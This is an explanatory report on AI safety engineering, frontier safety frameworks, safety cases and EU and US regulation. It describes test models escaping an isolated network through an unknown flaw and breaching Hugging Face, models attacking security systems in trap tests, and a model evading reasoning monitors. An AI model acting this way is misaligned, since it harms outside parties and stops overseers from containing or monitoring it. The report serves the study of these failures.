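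So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the language-model group's completion rate runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, their best estimate was that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range still included no effect.

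The trial came closer to measuring risk than a written biology test does, because it measured what people achieved with a model's help. Hong and colleagues point to the gap between the models' strong scores on written tests and what the participants achieved. But the trial covers only part of the risk. The participants already had a laboratory and a list of materials, so it did not test whether a model can help someone obtain these, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called the real question. It also could not show how many people would try to make a weapon.

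The result supports their view that laboratory skill was a bigger obstacle than information in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. This kind of evidence can go out of date quickly. In AISI's cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into a network that its successor broke into every time. A regulator who relied on the trial today would have to assume that models' abilities have improved more slowly in biology than in hacking.

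### The accident at OpenAI

The examples so far involve someone who wants to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused a security breach at another company even though nobody had asked them to attack it.

OpenAI (2026) was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, on hacking exercises. To measure the most they could do, it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. The test ran in an isolated part of its network, where the models could install software only through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the exercises, so they broke into its systems and took the answers.

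Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At first, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity independently, and that Hugging Face had already stopped it when the two companies made contact.

OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the exercises and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It called the incident unprecedented and concluded that security and safety have to keep pace with what models can do. It promised stronger containment, closer monitoring and better alignment.

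Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks this account excuses the company. In an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute, she said that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that it suits OpenAI to present its models as having intentions of their own. Two months later, she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the models well before they reached Hugging Face's data, according to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage.

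OpenAI's response supports much of this. After the incident, it introduced strict controls on how it configures its infrastructure and said they would slow its research. This suggests that stricter controls had been available and the company had preferred to work faster. Security engineers commonly assume that any single barrier may fail and add another barrier or an alarm behind it, which can help even when a flaw is unknown and so can't be repaired.

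"Perfectly" still seems too strong, because other testers had similar failures. OpenAI has described separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outside organisations. CyberScoop reported that AISI also found its own research system had taken "unsanctioned" actions online, including potentially harmful activity directed at real people. AISI exists to test dangerous models, so it may have neglected the basics too, or the basics may be harder to apply to agents that search for a way out, or both. The two explanations lead to much the same advice, since a company has to contain the agent whether or not it describes the agent as having a goal.

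### Is internal testing a use?

The incident seems at first to refute the defined-use view. OpenAI says the prototype was a research model it never intended to release. The prototype had no customers, so an assessor who waited for a product would never have assessed it.

But the test itself had a task, a group of users and an operating environment. That makes it a defined use, and a system in the US military standard's sense. An assessor could have filled in Khlaaf's categories for it:

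| Field | A possible entry for the test |
|---|---|
| Application | Measuring how well models can break into computers |
| Users and agents | Researchers, security staff, and outside companies that the models might reach |
| Vector | The connection through which the models install software |
| Assets | OpenAI's network and other companies' data |
| Hazard | An agent with the task of attacking computers, and with its safeguards off, has a possible route to the internet |
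| Safety requirement | Nothing the agent sends reaches a computer outside the test |

Someone who knew only the purpose of the test could have written most of these entries beforehand, though they are easier to write after the event. Identifying the hazard does not require predicting that the models would look for the answers at Hugging Face.

Governments have started to address the risks of testing itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that American agencies published voluntary guidance in October on securing the environments where developers test models. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian government asks organisations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, limit its permissions and practise shutting it down. It also warns them against relying only on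 instructions or the model's built-in safeguards. The Australian guidance does not cover the environments where organisations use agents in their ordinary work, so testing is assessed separately.

The incident therefore doesn't refute Khlaaf's position, and her complaint about basic engineering practices depends on treating the test as a system that someone should have made safe. But if testing counts as a use, her position has to change so that the first assessment is due as soon as the developer runs the model, long before any company buys access to it. The developer, not its customers, has to do that assessment.

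Unlike the hospital, OpenAI could not have looked up the danger beforehand, because how much damage an escaped agent could do depends on the abilities the test is meant to measure. A chemist with an unfamiliar substance has the same problem, and treats the substance as toxic until tests show otherwise. A developer could likewise contain each new model as if it were somewhat more capable than the last one, and relax the controls later. This would be slow and expensive, and would sometimes prove unnecessary.

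AI companies' policies partly reflect this reasoning, because they tie stricter safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI, for instance, defines its highest level of cyber danger by a model's abilities, without mentioning a product.

### Can anyone specify what an open-ended agent should do?

OpenAI knew what its test was for, but developers also hope to build agents that decide for themselves what to do next, perhaps for years. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody could write a specification for such an agent.

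Byrnes, now a full-time AI safety researcher, spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated margin of error and under a stated range of conditions. They understood the device well enough to predict each test result, and took any mismatch as a sign that they had missed something.

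Byrnes then imagines an AI agent that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An agent that could invent one would be valuable because its owners would not have to tell it what to do. This is a worse problem for Khlaaf's method than a long list of uses, because the owners could not define correct behavior in advance, while the hospital could at least say what a correct discharge summary contains.

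Byrnes thinks more testing would not solve the problem. A car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail at high speed in cold rain. Similarly, an agent that works for years in a changing world will meet conditions that its developers could not safely reproduce in a laboratory. Byrnes still calls engineering standards "the bare minimum" for getting such an agent right the first time, but admits that he doesn't know how to apply them. He guesses that a specification would have to describe the agent's motives or disposition more than its actions. That would make safety much more a property of the model than Leveson or Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

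One reply is that engineers need to specify only what must not happen, rather than everything the agent should do. A reader of Byrnes's essay connects this with Leveson's methods. For example, if lightning must never strike a piece of equipment, its engineers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, whatever else the equipment does.

Byrnes had anticipated a version of this reply, that the agent need only obey the law. An agent that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it can follow the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" could replace the whole list. Nobody understands these systems well enough to show that one will obey either the list or that instruction.

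This answer is strong against rules that the agent itself has to obey, but weaker against Leveson's kind of constraint, which applies to the whole system, so something other than the agent can enforce it. The requirement that nothing leave OpenAI's test network is precise. An engineer could write it without knowing what the models would try, and a simple device could check it without understanding them. The requirement was broken in July because the barrier had a flaw and there were too few safeguards behind it, and engineers know how to improve both.

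If an agent runs a company, its owners cannot keep it safe by cutting it off from the world, because the agent has to send messages, sign contracts and spend money. They could cap its spending or require a person to approve large payments. But an ordinary program cannot tell an honest contract from a fraudulent one, just as a model cannot tell an honest email from the first step of an attack.

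## Do AI developers' safety frameworks work as safety standards?

The developer is the first organisation that could assess an open-ended agent, and it may be the only one if it never releases the model. Many developers have published a policy for such assessments, called a *frontier safety framework*, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will put in place before it continues. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These frameworks are the closest thing AI companies have to a safety standard for a general-purpose model, although each company writes its own and judges whether it has complied.

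### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

A framework usually has four steps. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance (the *capability threshold*), tests each new model for it, adds safeguards if the model has it, and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI took its Astra model through these steps in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems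 when given only a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser, and it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

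The safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions itself. To test for the second danger, OpenAI set traps in simulated hacking exercises like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests, since even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

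On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the safeguards on its model Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later, but let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The framework seems to have affected OpenAI's actions, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI also decided what counted as sufficient. In August it had said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI is writing them for itself, which an aircraft maker cannot do with airworthiness rules when its design gets close to a limit.

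### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on fixed rules. It has four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic recommends what a developer should be able to argue:

| Threshold | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
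| The model can replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| The model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit serious sabotage | It will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| The model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automated research | No user, company insider or model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

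Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It already faced this problem in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The arguments in the table are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if its competitors don't. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. GovAI's researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.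 That is a reasonable defence of the policy as a statement of intent, but the policy is weaker as a standard, because a company should have to meet a safety standard whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic publishes a *risk report* on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve it if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information.

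The policy also lets Anthropic be more cautious than its rules require. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at will, so customers cannot treat it as a rule.

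### What Khlaaf and West object to

Khlaaf and West argued in 2025 that frameworks like these replace safety engineering with something weaker. They say a capability is not a hazard, so tests of what a model can do don't show how a particular system might hurt someone. They also criticize developers for using "red-teaming", in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, instead of established methods such as hazard and operability studies.

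They are right about the difference, but a capability threshold can still usefully trigger a risk assessment. Both companies also consider *threat models*, which describe how an ability could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, requires it to consider the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that systematic safety thinking could make capability evaluations more useful.

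Their objection about numbers is harder to answer. They criticised claims such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe" because nobody had defined the words or set a limit that could be checked. OpenAI's newer framework does put a figure on severity, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities too, but its rules for accepting a risk do not state the highest acceptable probability. Under those rules, a yearly chance of either one in 100 or one in a million could count as acceptable. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" does not set a maximum probability either.

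Anthropic largely agrees with Khlaaf and West about who should judge safety. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate, though for now its own executives decide.

Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind described using a safety case to set a target for its safeguards. Traditionally, the target comes first and the safety case shows that the system meets it in a specific application. The order matters because a garage door maker that measured its door's reversing time before choosing the limit could always choose one that the door met.

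### Can a safety case cover a whole model?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) keeps closer to the traditional meaning of a safety case by defining it for "a given operational context". The paper also distinguishes a safety case, which covers one system, from a framework, which is a company's policy for all its advanced models. A safety case must therefore show that the company followed its policy and also explain why following it makes the risk acceptable.

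But they use "context" broadly. It means roughly the setting in which people use the model, including who has access and how, and they expect it often to be a widespread release with open-ended use. Their illustrative example has these parts:

- Anyone with a free online account can use the model through a programming interface.
- An AI assistant watches for violations of the usage policy and reports them to staff.
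- The case allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model. Once improvements exceed its allowances, the developer must write a new case.
- The yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million.

The last item is the kind of number that Khlaaf and West want, although it does not come from a public body. However, it is hard to prove that a model meets it. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 30 million years without such an event, by the formula used for the hospital's tests. Buhl and colleagues instead sketch an *inability argument*, in which experts identify the abilities a model would need to cause such harm and tests show that it lacks them. This could be convincing for a weak model, but even a good test result does not show that the remaining probability of harm is one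 in 10 million rather than one in 10,000.

The argument also fails once a model has the dangerous ability, as Astra does with hacking. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use the ability to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

A limit for each system also does not cap the total risk from all systems. If 12 companies each ran ten models at exactly this limit, the combined yearly probability would be about one in 83,000. Someone would have to decide whether that was tolerable, and no single developer could. This seems to be the strongest part of Anthropic's point about competitors.

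### A safety case that starts before release

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering, share many of Khlaaf and West's concerns in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but they think AI developers can repair the method. They mainly object that developers focus their safety cases on the release decision and in effect argue that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem when testing it. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that.

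They also criticise safety cases that leave out the reasoning. One published template attaches test results directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough to support it.

Their own worked case begins with the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It considers two events that could make this false. The model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could show *deceptive alignment*, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the case lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

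Feakins and colleagues also show how a developer might work through the risk from weapons:

1. The training data contain relevant information, and there are too many data to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering.
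4. A named person accepts the remaining risk or pays for more safeguards.

That person must also consider side effects, because a control for one danger may increase another. For example, training a model on human feedback can make it more likely to flatter its users.

This record would help an outside reviewer find a missing step. But the worked case draws its evidence from published research on various systems, so it shows how to organise an argument without showing that any particular model is safe. It also doesn't supply the missing probability. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost. Without such a limit, a developer could call a very large risk acceptable because reducing it was expensive.

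### Is "through our interface, with these safeguards" enough?

Suppose a developer writes a safety case for a model that people use through its own interface, with its filters and monitoring switched on. This describes the users and part of the operating environment, but not the task. Whether that is enough depends on the claim:

| Claim | Is this context specific enough? |
|---|---|
| An account holder cannot get serious help making a biological weapon | Largely, because the developer controls access, filters and monitoring |
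| A thief cannot get that help by stealing the weights | No, because the weights would work without the interface |
| An agent does nothing its user has not authorised | Partly, because customers choose many of its tools and permissions |
| A hospital discharge summary gives the correct dose | No, because this depends on the notes, the staff and the hospital's checks |

The first claim doesn't need a defined task because it names a particular harm. An epidemic would be just as severe whether the attacker used a chat app or a legal research tool, so the usual argument that severity varies with use has little force here. The likelihood of an epidemic still depends on how many people try to cause one, how persistent they are, and whether the safeguards work in other companies' products, where tools or instructions may make the model less likely to refuse.

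Even for catastrophic risks, a safety case that covers only the public interface may leave out the setting where harm is more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

A developer may also deploy the same model in several contexts at once. Astra's test results for advanced hacking came from a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get, and OpenAI gives some approved users access to those abilities. The safety argument for ordinary accounts does not cover these users, so their access needs a separate argument. A safety case for "our interface with these safeguards" can therefore support a narrow claim about misuse, as long as the safeguards and access rules stay the same, but not the claim that the model is safe.

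### General standards for developers

Other organisations have tried to write guidance for all developers to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four parts cover setting up responsibilities, describing the context, measuring risks and managing them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. It has also drafted guidance on misuse of foundation models, in which it asks developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk and manage it before release.

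Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the NIST framework into a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI. They ask developers to set limits for unacceptable risk, consider foreseeable misuse and use the results when deciding whether to go ahead. They also propose that, when companies divide this work, each should take on the tasks for which it has substantially more information or ability than the others.

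OpenAI says the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 influenced its practice. All these documents are mainly management standards or guidance, and none limits how much risk a model may pose. NIST leaves that limit to the organisation using its framework. NIST's draft on misuse and the Berkeley profile come closest to assessing a product, because they cover the decision to release a particular model. But two companies could follow the same steps, set different limits and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

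### Joining upstream and downstream safety

The developer's work and the hospital's work could form parts of one assessment. McDermid, Jia and Habli call the developer's part *upstream* safety, which deals with a model's general abilities and behaviour before anyone defines its use. The hospital's part is *downstream* safety, which deals with a system in its context, as traditional safety engineering does. They think each could improve the other.

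Downstream engineers know about *common-mode failures*, in which one cause disables several protections at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest using this idea to judge a model's guardrails, since one disguised request might get past a refusal, a filter and a monitor.

Information can also flow the other way. One of their examples is a language model that a company trains further to plan voyages for autonomous ships. If the developer reports that the model sometimes invents facts, the ship's engineers could ask what would happen if it invented a safe water depth. They could then use ordinary software to check every route against a chart.

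The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, gives this a more formal structure. BIG stands for balanced (it considers safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it brings the social and technical evidence into one case) and grounded (it keeps to established principles such as attention to context). The argument about a foundation model becomes one part of a larger case about the system that uses it. That larger case could include a finding that the model rarely helps with weapons, but it would still need evidence about patients.

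For the discharge-letter tool, the work might be divided like this:

| Part of the case | What the developer supplies | What the hospital adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fixed version, and notice before it changes | A check that the hospital is running the version it tested |
| Performance | Error rates on described tasks, with the settings used | Error rates on its own patient records |
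| Known limits | Ways the model and its safeguards fail | The harm each failure could cause on the wards |
| Assumptions of use | For example, that a qualified person reads each draft | Evidence that staff really do this |
| Tolerable risk | The limit used for catastrophic misuse, preferably set by a public body | A limit for harm to patients, under the rules for health care |
| Problems after release | Warnings to all customers | Reports of incidents to the developer |

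This arrangement resembles conditional approval in other industries, although the developer can promise less than an engine maker can. It also needs someone with the authority to reject the completed case. A two-person company that had to complete the right-hand column without help might copy the developer's claims.

Developers' and deployers' safety measures have to fit together, because a developer's safeguard can create a hazard where the model is used. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and warns that this can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks that don't seem related to hacking. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the programming interface, the task stops. If the monitor stops an agent that is moving a hospital's medicine orders to a new system, after it has cancelled the old orders but before it has entered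 the new ones, patients could miss their medicines. Only the hospital can identify that hazard, and only if it knows how the monitor behaves.

### What a hospital could use today

Developers already publish some of what the hospital needs. Engineers can act on the warning about interrupted tasks, for example, by making the agent enter each new order before cancelling the old one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to, so a customer should not rely on reading that reasoning as its only protection.

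Much of the overview compares the new model with the old one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the rate fell from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 0.02 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The hospital needs the actual rate, preferably from work similar to its own. OpenAI directs readers to a longer system card for details, but results from coding tasks would still be weak evidence of how the model handles discharge letters.

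Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a safety case. The August report sets out numbered claims about misalignment, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good test results less reassuring. But these reports concern catastrophic risks, so a hospital could accept every claim and still not know how often a model gives wrong doses. Anthropic also doesn't publish a new report with every release. It adds a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, but a smaller update could still change how the model handles medicines.

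The most useful missing document would be a list of assumptions for customers to check. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. If it shared those conditions with customers, they could at least tell when the justification might not hold for their product. For ordinary errors such as a wrong dose, the developer would have to write a separate list, starting with the tasks and settings it had tested.

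## How does the law treat a product with no single purpose?

A developer has little reason to write a list of assumptions for its customers unless someone requires it. Governments could do so, but most product safety law depends on what a product is for, so lawmakers face the same difficulty as safety engineers. The EU has responded with separate duties for uses and for models. American law on medical software depends on the maker's intended use, while the main AI bills before Congress focus on models and their developers.

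### How a stated purpose makes a system "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act grew out of product safety law. It defines risk much as engineers do, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. The strictest duties for AI products depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The *provider* is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

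The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) generally classifies a system as *high-risk* if its intended purpose is on a list that includes filtering job applications, assessing people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. AI in products such as medical devices is also high-risk if other EU laws require an independent check of the product's safety.

The provider of a high-risk system must do much of what Khlaaf recommends for a defined use. It must identify the risks of the intended use, consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system against limits it has set in advance for that purpose. It must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the Act sets no maximum for that risk, and for most uses on the list, including recruitment, the provider can check its own compliance.

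This procedure is hard to start for a general chatbot. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* asks what the intended purpose of a system "designed for an infinite number of uses" could be. If the provider doesn't present its chatbot as a recruitment tool, it may stay outside the high-risk rules even if many managers use it to sort job applications. The rule on foreseeable misuse doesn't change this, because it applies only to systems that already count as high-risk.

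The duties can pass to a customer instead. Suppose a recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants. Because this purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, the agency can become the system's legal provider and have to assess it. The original provider must normally hand over technical information, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency could have to assess the system without that information.

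### Why general-purpose models have separate duties

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, did not cover general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after generative AI spread rapidly, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Developers must now document these models and tell companies that build products on them what the models can and cannot do. This gives those companies some of the information they need, but much less than an engine maker's installation manual provides.

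Developers have further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

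The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also add a model for other reasons, such as its number of business users. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. None of these tests requires a stated use, so a developer cannot avoid them by disclaiming one.

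A developer that sells a system built on its own model has duties for both the model and the system, according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This is close to the combination of upstream and downstream assessment that McDermid and colleagues want, but the Act does not require anyone to join the two assessments into one safety case.

### Does "systemic risk" name one kind of risk?

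Khlaaf insists on separating capabilities, hazards and risks, and on that basis engineers have grounds to object that the term "systemic risk" lumps unlike risks together. A model that helps someone release a nerve agent could kill thousands of people in a day, while one that subtly manipulates voters might do its damage over years, through millions of conversations that each look harmless. These dangers differ in severity, in who is exposed and in which safeguards would help, so finding that a model "has systemic risk" is of little use to an engineer.

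Another weakness of the definition is that it measures advanced capabilities against those of the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model could therefore fall behind the leaders without becoming any less dangerous. The fixed number of training operations avoids that problem, but better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with part of the complaint. It is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

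- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- people losing control of a model
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. For each one they identify, they set levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. This treats each risk separately, but developers still choose the limits, as they do under their own safety frameworks.

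The chapter also includes a principle of *contextual risk assessment and mitigation*. It applies only to models, but its signatories accept that they should consider the systems people will build around those models, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, including connected software and the computing power available when the model runs. When testing a model, they should give it tools similar to those it will have in planned products.

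This principle is consistent with the evidence that models refuse harmful requests less often when they can use tools. But the principle concerns context in general, and would not require the developer to find out how carefully one hospital's pharmacist reads discharge letters.

### Which EU rules apply now?

The EU changed the timetable in 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed most of the high-risk duties. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates, which are the last three in this table:

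| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and a duty to mark synthetic content from generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

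The model duties will therefore have applied for 28 months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. The EU is regulating models first, although it added them later to a law that was originally about uses. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

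Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted and listed it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025. As with other management standards, following it will not show that a particular product is safe.

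All ten subjects concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with stated purposes for much longer. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from the product's labels, advertisements and design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of what a maker intends.

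EU law also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose. In 2012 the EU's highest court considered ActiveTwo, a product that records electrical activity in the human body, including the brain. A competitor wanted to stop its manufacturer, BioSemi, from selling it without medical certification, but BioSemi said it was not for medical use. The court held that equipment of this kind is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Two identical machines could therefore need different approvals if their makers described them differently.

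Suppose a company offers a chatbot for "any topic" and states that it does not diagnose or treat illness. A user describes chest pain, and the chatbot answers that it sounds like a heart attack and recommends aspirin. The model could give the same answer in several products, but American law would probably treat them differently:

| Product | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| The general chatbot, with its disclaimer | Probably not a device, although the FDA could look beyond the disclaimer |
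| The same chatbot, advertised to patients as a way to find out whether they are having a heart attack | A device |
| Another company's tool, which suggests long-term treatments to doctors and shows its reasons | Possibly exempt, if doctors can check the reasons for themselves |
| A tool that tells doctors what to do in an emergency | Probably a device, because they have no time to check |

The last two rows depend on an exemption for *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. This helps companies that sell to doctors, but the exemption does not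 cover software that advises patients directly.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether general models give advice that would make a product a medical device. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 simulated clinical cases and compared the answers with the FDA's criteria. Both models readily gave such advice, although the FDA had not authorised any language model for that purpose. The models did so even when told not to, and most often in emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

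The study shows that a disclaimer, or even an instruction to the model, may not control what a chatbot does, but it doesn't show that the advice was harmful. If a bystander asks a chatbot how to help a collapsed stranger, an immediate instruction to call an ambulance is "device-like" and may save a life. To judge whether such a product was safe, a regulator would still have to measure how often the advice was wrong and what people did with it.

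In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it said was not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use does include diagnosing people from their symptoms, and that the FDA should be obliged to step in. The FDA had not done so when they wrote in May. Their case is stronger against a product with "Health" in its name than against a general-purpose chatbot, because the name and design are evidence of how the company expects people to use it.

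*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for chatbots that behave like therapists, what the product does should count for more than what its maker calls it. It is hard to decide where to stop applying this principle, since a search engine or a medical encyclopaedia can also tell people what their symptoms might mean, and few people want either to need approval as a medical device.

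A company that sells a medical product built on a general model has to commit to a specific use. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines how such a company could support claims about safety and performance under EU law after fine-tuning a model for one medical task. The regulator then has a task and a group of patients to consider, and the company can do the kind of assessment the hospital did for its discharge letters.

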